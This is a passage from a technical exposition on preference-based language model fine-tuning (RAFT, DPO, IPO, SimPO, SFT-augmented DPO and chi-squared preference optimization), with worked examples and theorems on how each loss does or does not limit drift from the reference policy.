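| 5 | Best of 32,768 | 9.40 | Almost 1 |
| 10 | Best of about 1.07 billion | 19.79 | Almost 1 |

The KL column assumes that every response is improbable. In the example, C has a probability of 0.001, so the KL could not exceed $-\ln 0.001$, or 6.9 nats, even with all the probability on C.

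Sessa and colleagues use this compounding deliberately. Their method imitates best-of-2 sampling from an anchor policy and periodically replaces the anchor with the current policy, so the reward keeps rising without a large $K$ at any step. They also warn that too large a total $K$ eventually causes overoptimization. The restraint therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as on $K$, and a developer who stops RAFT after two rounds imposes a much tighter limit than one who waits for the reward to level off.

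The calculation assumes that each round fits its target exactly and that no two responses have the same reward, but real rewards often tie. If an automatic checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, the reference policy is right half the time, and selection among correct answers is random, the KL cannot exceed $\ln 2$ after any number of rounds. Once all $K$ samples are correct, selection has no effect.

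Exact fitting is even less realistic. Dong and colleagues keep only one response per prompt in each round, which is far too little to reveal the whole best-of-K distribution for any prompt. The model learns what the winning responses have in common across prompts and moves only part of the way toward each target. For these reasons, the model usually drifts much less in a real run than the table suggests, and the KL that Dong and colleagues measured in RAFT runs is a better guide than the formula.

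Imperfect fitting can also add drift unrelated to selection. The formula limits the distance to the target distribution, but a network that misses the target may end up further away. Sampling at a temperature below 1 is one way this can happen. The candidates are then more typical than the policy's ordinary output, so training on them makes the policy less varied even at $K = 1$, where there is no selection.

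## What direct preference losses constrain and what they leave free

If the data and the length of training don't keep the policy near its starting point, only the loss can do so in a direct preference method. DPO's loss is derived from RLHF's KL-penalized objective, and the algebra is exact, but a preference dataset is not enough to guarantee that the trained policy stays close to the reference.

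### From the KL-penalized objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt, dividing the RLHF objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the denominator, which becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. These values don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, the normalizer $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

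$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normalizer $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

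This formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues therefore solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term, which contains the normalizer, is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is then $\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the log ratio for $y_w$ minus the log ratio for $y_l$. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and maximizing the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the *implicit reward*.

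In the earlier example, where only A earned a reward of 1 and $\beta$ was 1, the optimal policy raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 and lowers B's from 0.3 to 0.16. Their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, while their true rewards are 1 and 0. Both implicit rewards are too low by $\log Z$, about 0.62, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

The log ratio requires the reference policy to give every response a positive probability, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues assume in their proof. Language models formally meet this condition because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

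A policy can fit the comparisons without being the RLHF optimum. At the optimum, the reward equation holds for every response, but the loss depends only on the responses in the data. If the implicit reward differences were right for all responses, they would determine the policy, because probabilities sum to one. When they are right only for the compared responses, the total probability of those responses is undetermined. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the claimed equivalence of DPO and RLHF requires an accurate implicit reward for every prompt and response, whereas supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over the training distribution.

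### When preferences are nearly unanimous

DPO can also fail to keep the policy close to the reference within a compared pair. Suppose every labeler prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry model can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite, and the closed-form optimum then gives B zero probability for any $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

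Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples of them often are. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen labelers will all choose A about half the time. With a single label per pair, the data always look unanimous. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF partly avoids this problem because reward models in practice underfit such data and don't approach infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

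"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to how the objective scores preference probabilities. Its general objective maximizes the expected value of $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ minus $\beta$ times the KL, where $y'$ comes from the policy that generated the data and $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 on this scale, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. IPO uses $\Psi(q)=q, $ so raising a preference probability can never add more than 1.

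This choice leads to IPO's fixed target. If A and B appear equally often in the data and A always wins, then A beats a random draw from the data three quarters of the time and B does so one quarter of the time, counting a draw of the same response as half a win. The difference is one half, so the optimal $h$ is $1/(2\beta)$. The table shows where each loss is smallest when labelers compare the same pair many times and $\beta$ is 0.1.

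| Share of labelers preferring A | Optimal $h$ under DPO | Optimal $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No finite value | 5.0 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so the absolute sizes matter less than how the values in each column end. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern on toy problems with three possible responses and no language model. After 18,000 training steps on a consistent ranking, DPO had put all the probability on the top response for every $\beta$ they tried. It also drove the probability of any response that never won a comparison to zero. With IPO, a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference.

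Their argument concerns the minimum of the loss, which real training may never reach. The DPO gradient raises $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ with a strength proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, and the reference policy affects only this strength. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the gap $h$ is 20, and 0.007 when it is 50. For a single pair considered alone, $h$ therefore grows roughly as $\log(t)/\beta$, where $t$ is the number of steps. A larger $\beta$ still means a smaller gap after any realistic amount of training, even though the gap has the same limit.

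On a unanimous pair, DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart, but more and more weakly. The hinge version of SLiC stops pushing once the gap $h$ reaches $1/\beta$. Only IPO's gradient reverses and pulls the policy back when the gap exceeds its target.

IPO's target is measured from the reference policy's own preference, so a pair can reach zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. Suppose the target is 5 nats and the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^6$ (about 400) times as likely as the chosen one. At zero loss, the rejected response is still about 2.7 times as likely. Log probabilities of whole responses are sums over many tokens, so the reference gap can easily exceed 5 nats.

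IPO also restrains the policy less than its penalty appears to. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that both DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far either probability is from its reference value.

### A loss on differences between log ratios

If training multiplies the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor, both log ratios change by the same amount and $h$ stays the same. Any loss that depends on the policy only through $h$ therefore doesn't change either, whether the two probabilities rise or fall.

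Let the reference policy give A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and let the data contain only comparisons of A with B. Consider two trained policies:

$$\pi_1 = (0.5,\; 0.3,\; 0.2), \qquad \pi_2 = (0.005,\; 0.003,\; 0.992).$$

Under both $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, A is 5/3 times as likely as B, so $h$ is $\ln(5/3)$, or 0.51. The two policies therefore have the same DPO loss for every $\beta$, and the same IPO loss. But the reverse KL from the reference policy is 0.03 nats for $\pi_1$ and 1.55 nats for $\pi_2$. $\pi_2$ almost always produces a response that no labeler compared with anything.

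The KL splits into two parts. Let $s$ be the combined probability of A and B, and $q$ the share of it that goes to A. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = s\left[q\ln\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}\right] + \left[s\ln\frac{s}{0.8} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.2}\right].$$

The comparisons fix $q$ at 0.625 for both policies, so the first part is at most 0.03 nats. They do not constrain $s$, and the second part approaches 1.61 nats as $s$ approaches zero. If the reference probability of C were one in a million, that limit would be 13.8 nats.

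Both policies are also exact solutions of the RLHF objective, but for different rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.1, C's implicit reward is 0.02 below A's under $\pi_1$ and 0.60 above A's under $\pi_2$. The two reward functions agree about A and B. DPO inherits the KL penalty in the sense that its policy is optimal for some reward, but the data do not determine that reward for responses outside the comparisons.

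In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a low DPO loss guarantees near-optimal *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. They use a standard result to show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore puts the policy within ten percentage points of the best accuracy. But $\pi_2$ scores as well as $\pi_1$ on this measure, and they note that both responses can lose probability while the ratio rises.

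The same dependence on $h$ can push a policy away from a reference that needs no correction. At the start of training, $h$ is zero for every pair. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that moving $h$ away from zero lowers the DPO and IPO losses for almost any preference data. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and the reference policy already produces A four times as often as B. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO's optimal policy produces A 16 times as often as B. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any loss of this type that improves the policy on prompts where the reference was poor must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference was ideal.

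An "ideal" policy here is one that reflects the spread of human preferences. By that standard, the KL-penalized RLHF objective has the same fault, because its optimum also multiplies the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ everywhere.

### The null-space result

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues generalize the freedom in the three-response example with a theorem adapted from earlier work. They write the policy as a vector with one entry, $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for every possible prompt and response. Each comparison becomes a vector $q_i$ with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of $q_i$ and the policy vector is $h$ for that comparison. Stacking the $q_i$ as rows gives a matrix $Q$. Any change to the policy vector that $Q$ maps to zero (a vector in the *null space* of $Q$) leaves every $h$, and so the loss, unchanged.

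The theorem requires that some nonzero vector in the null space involve only responses that appear in the data, and that every prompt have at least one response that does not. The loss then has infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the data. We can construct one by starting from a minimum, lowering the log probabilities of some compared responses along the null space, and giving the freed probability to unseen responses.

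The first condition always holds. Each row of $Q$ has one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt, so lowering the log-probabilities of all the compared responses to that prompt by an equal amount cancels out. The second holds for any realistic dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues consider the first condition harder to meet and suggest conflicting preferences as a way to satisfy it, but it holds without them. Conflicting preferences matter because without them, DPO's loss keeps falling in some direction and never reaches a minimum.

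In one example, one labeler prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, with no data on C. Every policy that gives A and B equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, including (0.5, 0.5, 0) and, as a limit, (0, 0, 1).

The theorem does not predict which minimum training will reach. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues examined this using a small decision tree with three actions at each step, a simplified version of token-by-token generation. They trained a recurrent network on one preferred path, as in SFT, and then on a single comparison between two paths. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the probability of the compared paths fell, and a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the data. Ordinary gradient training can therefore end up at such solutions, but a tiny network trained on one comparison provides little evidence of how often large language models do so.

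### Coverage and unbounded reverse KL

Song and colleagues ask how much of the response space the data must cover for a method to guarantee good performance on the RLHF objective. *Global coverage* holds if there is a finite constant $C$ such that no policy can make any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. For any response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. *Local coverage* requires such a limit only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference.

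Coverage matters because training controls the reward error on the reference policy's responses, while performance depends on the error on the trained policy's responses. If training makes a response up to $C$ times as likely, errors on that response can count up to $C$ times as much. Song and colleagues prove that if the average squared reward error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ is the global constant, while for RLHF with online sampling, the smaller local constant is enough.

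They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference policy produces only A and B, never C, and so does the optimal policy. The learned policy multiplies the optimal probabilities of A and B by $\exp(-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta)$ and gives the remaining probability to C. Its implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for both A and B, so the average squared error is exactly $\varepsilon$, which the assumptions permit. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$, C receives 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference policy never produces C, the reverse KL is infinite and the RLHF objective is $-\infty$.

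Fitting comparisons can recover rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues assume, in DPO's favor, that its rewards are accurate including this constant, and the counterexample still works.

The result is limited in other respects. It proves that a bad policy exists among those that meet the accuracy condition, but not that training would find it. The true reward is bounded, so the value of $-\infty$ comes entirely from the KL term, and C might even be a good response. The construction also requires the reference policy to give C a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a million and A and B had equal rewards, the same shift would add about 1 nat to the KL term.

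Language models therefore formally satisfy global coverage, but only with a very large constant $C$. If the tokens in a 200-token response have a geometric mean probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of $10^{-200}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{200}$. This makes the theorem's upper bound far too large to provide a useful guarantee for DPO.

Song and colleagues show that IPO does no better. When the reference policy covers only A and B, any policy with the right ratio between their probabilities minimizes IPO's average loss, however much probability it gives to C. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already described a similar case in which the reference policy covers all three responses but the data cover only two. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data and the reference policy cover the same responses and that the trained policy stays within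 them. IPO's fixed target keeps the probabilities of a pair from separating too far, but it does not control their sum.

RLHF's guarantee holds because its optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose KL is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over the reference, so its reverse KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues use the same three-response example to acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would break this guarantee. They consider bounded rewards realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize them, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward.

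A bounded KL can still be large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the bound is 20 nats, far more than the 2.5 nats of a single best-of-32 selection. A reward model that overrated C by 0.6 would also lead RLHF to $\pi_2$, the policy that the DPO loss permits.

Online sampling makes a shift of this kind detectable during training. Of every thousand responses sampled from $\pi_2$, about 992 are C, and each adds 1.6 nats to the KL estimate. DPO's batches contain only A and B, so its loss does not change as probability shifts to C. Song and colleagues' fix, hybrid preference optimization, keeps the DPO loss and adds a reverse-KL penalty estimated from unlabeled policy samples. Other fixes add an SFT term or a different divergence.

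### Why a fall in both likelihoods can be useful

*Likelihood displacement* is a fall in the probability of chosen responses during preference training, as probability shifts to other responses. Despite the results above, this can be desirable, because a preference dataset seldom contains the best possible response to a prompt, and a policy can make a better response more likely only by making others less likely.

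Whether this helps depends on how the model generalizes. The theorems treat each response as a separate entry in a table, so learning about A doesn't change the estimate for C. But a neural network shares parameters across responses, so training on a comparison between two responses also changes its estimates for similar ones.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features: A is (1, 0), B is (0.5, 0.5) and C is (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the data compare only A and B. The printed weights of 10 and 1 would make A the best response, so the intended order must be 1 and 10, which gives rewards of 1 for A, 5.5 for B and 10 for C. B lies halfway between A and C, so a linear model that has learned how much better B is than A predicts that C is better still. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta$ at 5, the optimal policy assigns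 probabilities of 0.11 to A, 0.26 to B and 0.64 to C. The policy has improved even though both compared responses, including the preferred one, have become less likely.

They tested the idea on 100 artificial responses with 16 features each, using 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. With both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the average log probability of the preferred responses fell, while the log probability of the best response rose even though it was not in the data. They then removed the shared features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of them outside the data. DPO again moved probability to the unseen responses, but the comparisons now gave no information about which of those were good.

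Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues offer a different reason not to worry about every fall. Developers often train the reference policy on the chosen responses first. If its outputs then have the same distribution as those responses, the average log ratio of the chosen responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

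which is negative as soon as the policy moves at all. Some fall in likelihood is then the unavoidable result of any training. Song and colleagues doubt the premise, because reference policies usually generate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so their outputs should resemble the mixture of the two.

Both arguments show that likelihoods can fall while the policy improves, but neither establishes a limit on how far they can fall. In the feature example, the policy improves because C is as good as its features suggest. If C had an unrelated flaw that A and B lack, the comparisons, the loss and the trained policy would all be the same.

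### What changes without a reference ratio

SimPO compares responses using only the policy's own log probabilities per token, so its loss for a given policy does not depend on which model training started from. If all three responses have the same length, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ also have equal SimPO losses, so the policy is still free to move probability to C.

When the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, SimPO's loss stays the same if both log probabilities fall by the same amount per token, not by the same total. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training lowers both log probabilities by 60 nats. DPO's loss doesn't change. In SimPO, the chosen response loses 0.2 nats per token and the rejected one 0.3, so the gap between the averages widens and the loss falls. Length normalization therefore makes an equal total fall lower the loss when the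 chosen response is longer and raise it when the chosen response is shorter.

SimPO's logistic loss also has no finite minimum on unanimous pairs. The margin $\gamma$ increases the gap needed to reach a given loss but, unlike IPO's target, does not cap the gap. The push toward a larger gap also weakens much more slowly as the gap grows than it does in DPO. For two responses of 200 tokens, a SimPO beta of 2.5 multiplies the difference in total log probability by 2.5/200, or 0.0125, an eighth of the DPO beta of 0.1 used above. If the responses start out equally likely, a gap of 20 nats reduces the factor in DPO's gradient from 0.5 to 0.12, but leaves the corresponding factor in SimPO at 0.44 or more.

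Dropping the reference policy removes two of the problems described above. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, even if the starting model already orders it correctly by a wide margin, while SimPO pushes less on such pairs. A SimPO loss near zero also guarantees that the chosen response has the higher probability per token, whereas zero IPO loss can leave a pair in the wrong order. Both benefits concern the order within pairs. Song and colleagues proved their negative results for DPO and IPO, but they conjecture that the same reasoning applies to other offline methods that contrast two responses, a description that fits SimPO. SimPO also lacks the reference ratio that slows DPO down.

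## Why a supervised term or a stronger divergence can restrain drift

DPO gives the same loss to the policies $\pi_1 = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $\pi_2 = (0.005, 0.003, 0.992)$, because A is 5/3 times as likely as B under both. An SFT term on the chosen response, A, distinguishes them, because its loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, for $\pi_1$ and $-\ln 0.005$, or 5.30, for $\pi_2$.

### The SFT term as a forward KL

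Let $p_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt. The average SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = H(p_w) + \mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi).$$

Because the entropy $H(p_w)$ does not depend on the policy, minimizing the SFT loss minimizes a forward KL from the chosen responses to the policy, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO*. In the example, A is the only chosen response, so the entropy is zero and the two losses equal the corresponding KL values.

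This divergence grows quickly when a policy moves probability away from the responses in the data. If the divergence is $k$ nats, responses that are never chosen can have a combined probability of at most $1-e^{-k}$. That limit is 0.5 for $\pi_1$ and 0.995 for $\pi_2$.

However, the term measures distance from the chosen responses, not from the reference policy, which was (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in this example. The SFT loss is smallest for a policy that always answers A. That policy has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats from the reference, while $\pi_1$ has a reverse KL of only 0.03 nats.

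The supervised term also does not bound reverse KL. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B probabilities of about 0.5 each and C a probability of one in a million. A policy that gives A 0.5, B 0.001 and C 0.499 has the same SFT loss as the reference and a lower DPO loss, but its reverse KL is 6.5 nats.

The supervised term's direct limit on drift is even weaker for real responses. A 200-token response can have a probability as low as $10^{-200}$, and holding that probability steady leaves almost all the rest free to move among other responses. The supervised term restrains a language model mainly because raising the probability of one response also raises the probability of similar ones.

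### The adversarial derivation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrive at the SFT term from another direction. A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions, so they look for a policy that does well even under an unfavorable one. Let $y$ come from the policy and $y'$ from a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. Their objective is

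$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $r$ ranges over a class of reward functions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The inner minimization favors reward functions that give the policy a low score relative to the baseline, but a function that contradicts the comparisons raises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$. A larger $\eta$ makes the objective more pessimistic. The objective includes a baseline because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

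In the three-response example, let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let the baseline always answer A. No comparison involves C, so the minimization can give C a reward of 0 without fitting the comparisons any worse. The worst case for both policies is then a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the other two responses. In that case, the expected reward of $\pi_1$ is 0.5 below the baseline's, and that of $\pi_2$ is 0.995 below.

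As written, the objective needs a new search over reward functions for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues therefore exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, finding the best policy is the RLHF problem, whose solution $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ attains the value $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves

$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}.$$

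The next step is the substitution from the DPO derivation, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The normalizer cancels, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)$ plus a term that does not depend on $r$. The same substitution turns $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ into the DPO loss. Averaged over the data, the result is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h)\;+\;\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big].$$

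If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the second part is an SFT term on those responses.

Swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum can change the answer. Liu and colleagues prove that it does not if the reward class is compact and the objective is "convex-like" on it. Convex-like means that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighting of them, the class contains a third that makes the objective no larger than the weighted average of its values for those two, whatever the policy. A class that contains every weighted average of its members meets this condition. The KL term makes the best policy for each reward unique, so the policy from the easier problem also solves the original one.

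### The coverage assumption and the guarantee

The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi$ that the data cover, meaning any $\pi$ whose coefficient $\kappa_\pi$ is finite. For each reward function in the class, we divide the average error in the reward difference between $\pi$ and the baseline by the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs, and $\kappa_\pi$ is the largest such ratio. The data therefore need to cover only the baseline and one good policy, whereas Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs coverage of every policy.

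The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. It is then one of the candidates in the inner minimization, so up to a small data term the worst-case score of $\hat\pi$ cannot exceed its true score. This rules out overestimating the trained policy, and the remaining risk is undervaluing $\pi$. If a reward function has a root-mean-square error of $s$ on the pairs, it can undervalue $\pi$ by at most $\kappa_\pi s$, but it also raises the data loss by about $c s^2$ for some constant $c$. The net effect is at most

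$$\kappa_\pi s-\frac{c s^2}{\eta}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa_\pi^2\,\eta}{4c}.$$

With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$ and $\eta$ also proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, the result holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2(\kappa_\pi^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows with the size of the reward class and the confidence required. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, but its constants are large. With $R=1$, $\kappa_\pi=1$ and $\iota=10$, it takes about 29,000 comparisons to bring the bound below 1, the full range of the reward, even without the KL term.

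The SFT term in the theorem is also much weaker than the one developers often use. With the same constants and 29,000 comparisons, the theorem's $\eta$ is about 0.02. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005 in their experiments. Cho and colleagues describe a beta of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1 as common settings, which correspond to an $\eta$ of 10.

At those common settings, the SFT term pushes up the chosen response's log probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO loss does. DPO's push also fades as $h$ grows, while the SFT weight stays fixed. Cho and colleagues conclude that the SFT term can move the policy away from the reference. They mapped the combined loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's weakness, a weight of 1 favored the intended policies, and a weight of 10 favored policies far from the reference.

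### When the exchange fails

Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, because averaging the outputs of two networks can give an output that no single network of the same design can produce. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO with an SFT term can lose its guarantee when the condition fails.

A simplified version of their counterexample has one prompt and 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response a probability of 0.5, a worthless one 0.499, and two rare ones 0.0005 each. The reward class contains two functions. Both give a reward of 0.5 to the decent response and 0 to the worthless one, but each gives 1 to a different rare response and 0 to the other. In about 13% of datasets, neither rare response appears. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one.

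With a beta of 0.072, the policy for the wrong reward function half the time produces a rare response whose true reward is 0. The SFT term cannot prevent this, because the two candidate policies give identical probabilities to every response in the data. The original max-min objective avoids this problem because it allows policies that hedge between the two reward functions.

A larger beta reduces the loss from the mistake but also weakens the policy's response to correct rewards. The full construction adds a second prompt where this weaker response increases the loss. As a result, for any beta, DPO with an SFT term loses at least an amount proportional to $1/\log n$ with constant probability, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving a loss of that size requires squaring the number of comparisons. This rules out a general guarantee, but the construction uses an artificial class of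 two reward functions, so the result is weak evidence of how much the SFT term helps in practice, which ablations would have to measure.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose a stronger divergence instead. Let $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO compares $\log z$ for the two responses in a pair. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces this *link function* with $z+\log z$:

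$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta(z_w+\log z_w)-\beta(z_l+\log z_l)\big]\Big).$$

The clip keeps the reward difference within twice the largest possible reward. The new link function follows from an RLHF objective with two penalties, the usual KL and the chi-squared divergence

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z]-1\big).$$

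The KL part remains because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the DPO-style substitution then fails.

KL penalizes a response in proportion to $\log z$ and chi-squared in proportion to $z$, where $z$ is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales down the rest evenly. The KL is 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 50. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy under KL can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely, while adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty limits the factor to about 11.

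The reason for choosing this divergence is its link to reward errors. Let $e$ be the error of the learned reward on a response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|e|]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z\,|e|]\;\le\;\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

Training on the reference policy's responses can make the last factor small. The chi-squared divergence determines how much of that accuracy carries over to the new policy. KL gives no such bound, since it can be very small while the average of $z^2$ is very large.

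In the counterexample with the rare responses, χPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of 0.4%, compared with 50% under DPO, using the same wrong reward and the same beta of 0.072. The expected true reward is 0.49 with χPO and 0.25 with DPO.

The sample bound generalizes this. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, let $\mathcal{C}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$. With a suitable beta and ignoring constant factors, the trained policy falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

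$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for always giving the decent response and 2,000 for always giving one of the rare ones. The bound therefore promises to come close to well-covered policies, given enough data, but does not promise to find a rare excellent response. It needs no convexity. The best beta depends on $\mathcal{C}$, which the developer doesn't know, and a beta chosen without it replaces $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ with $\mathcal{C}$.

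Changing the link function alone does not prevent drift toward responses that are missing from the comparisons. If C never appears in the data, a policy of about (0.005, 0.0018, 0.993) has the same χPO loss as $\pi_1$. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the pairs come from the reference policy and that $V$ applies to all responses, including those missing from the data. The second assumption limits every response to about $1+V/\beta$ times its reference probability, where DPO would allow a factor of $e^{V/\beta}$. The clip in the loss does not enforce this limit on responses that appear in no pair.

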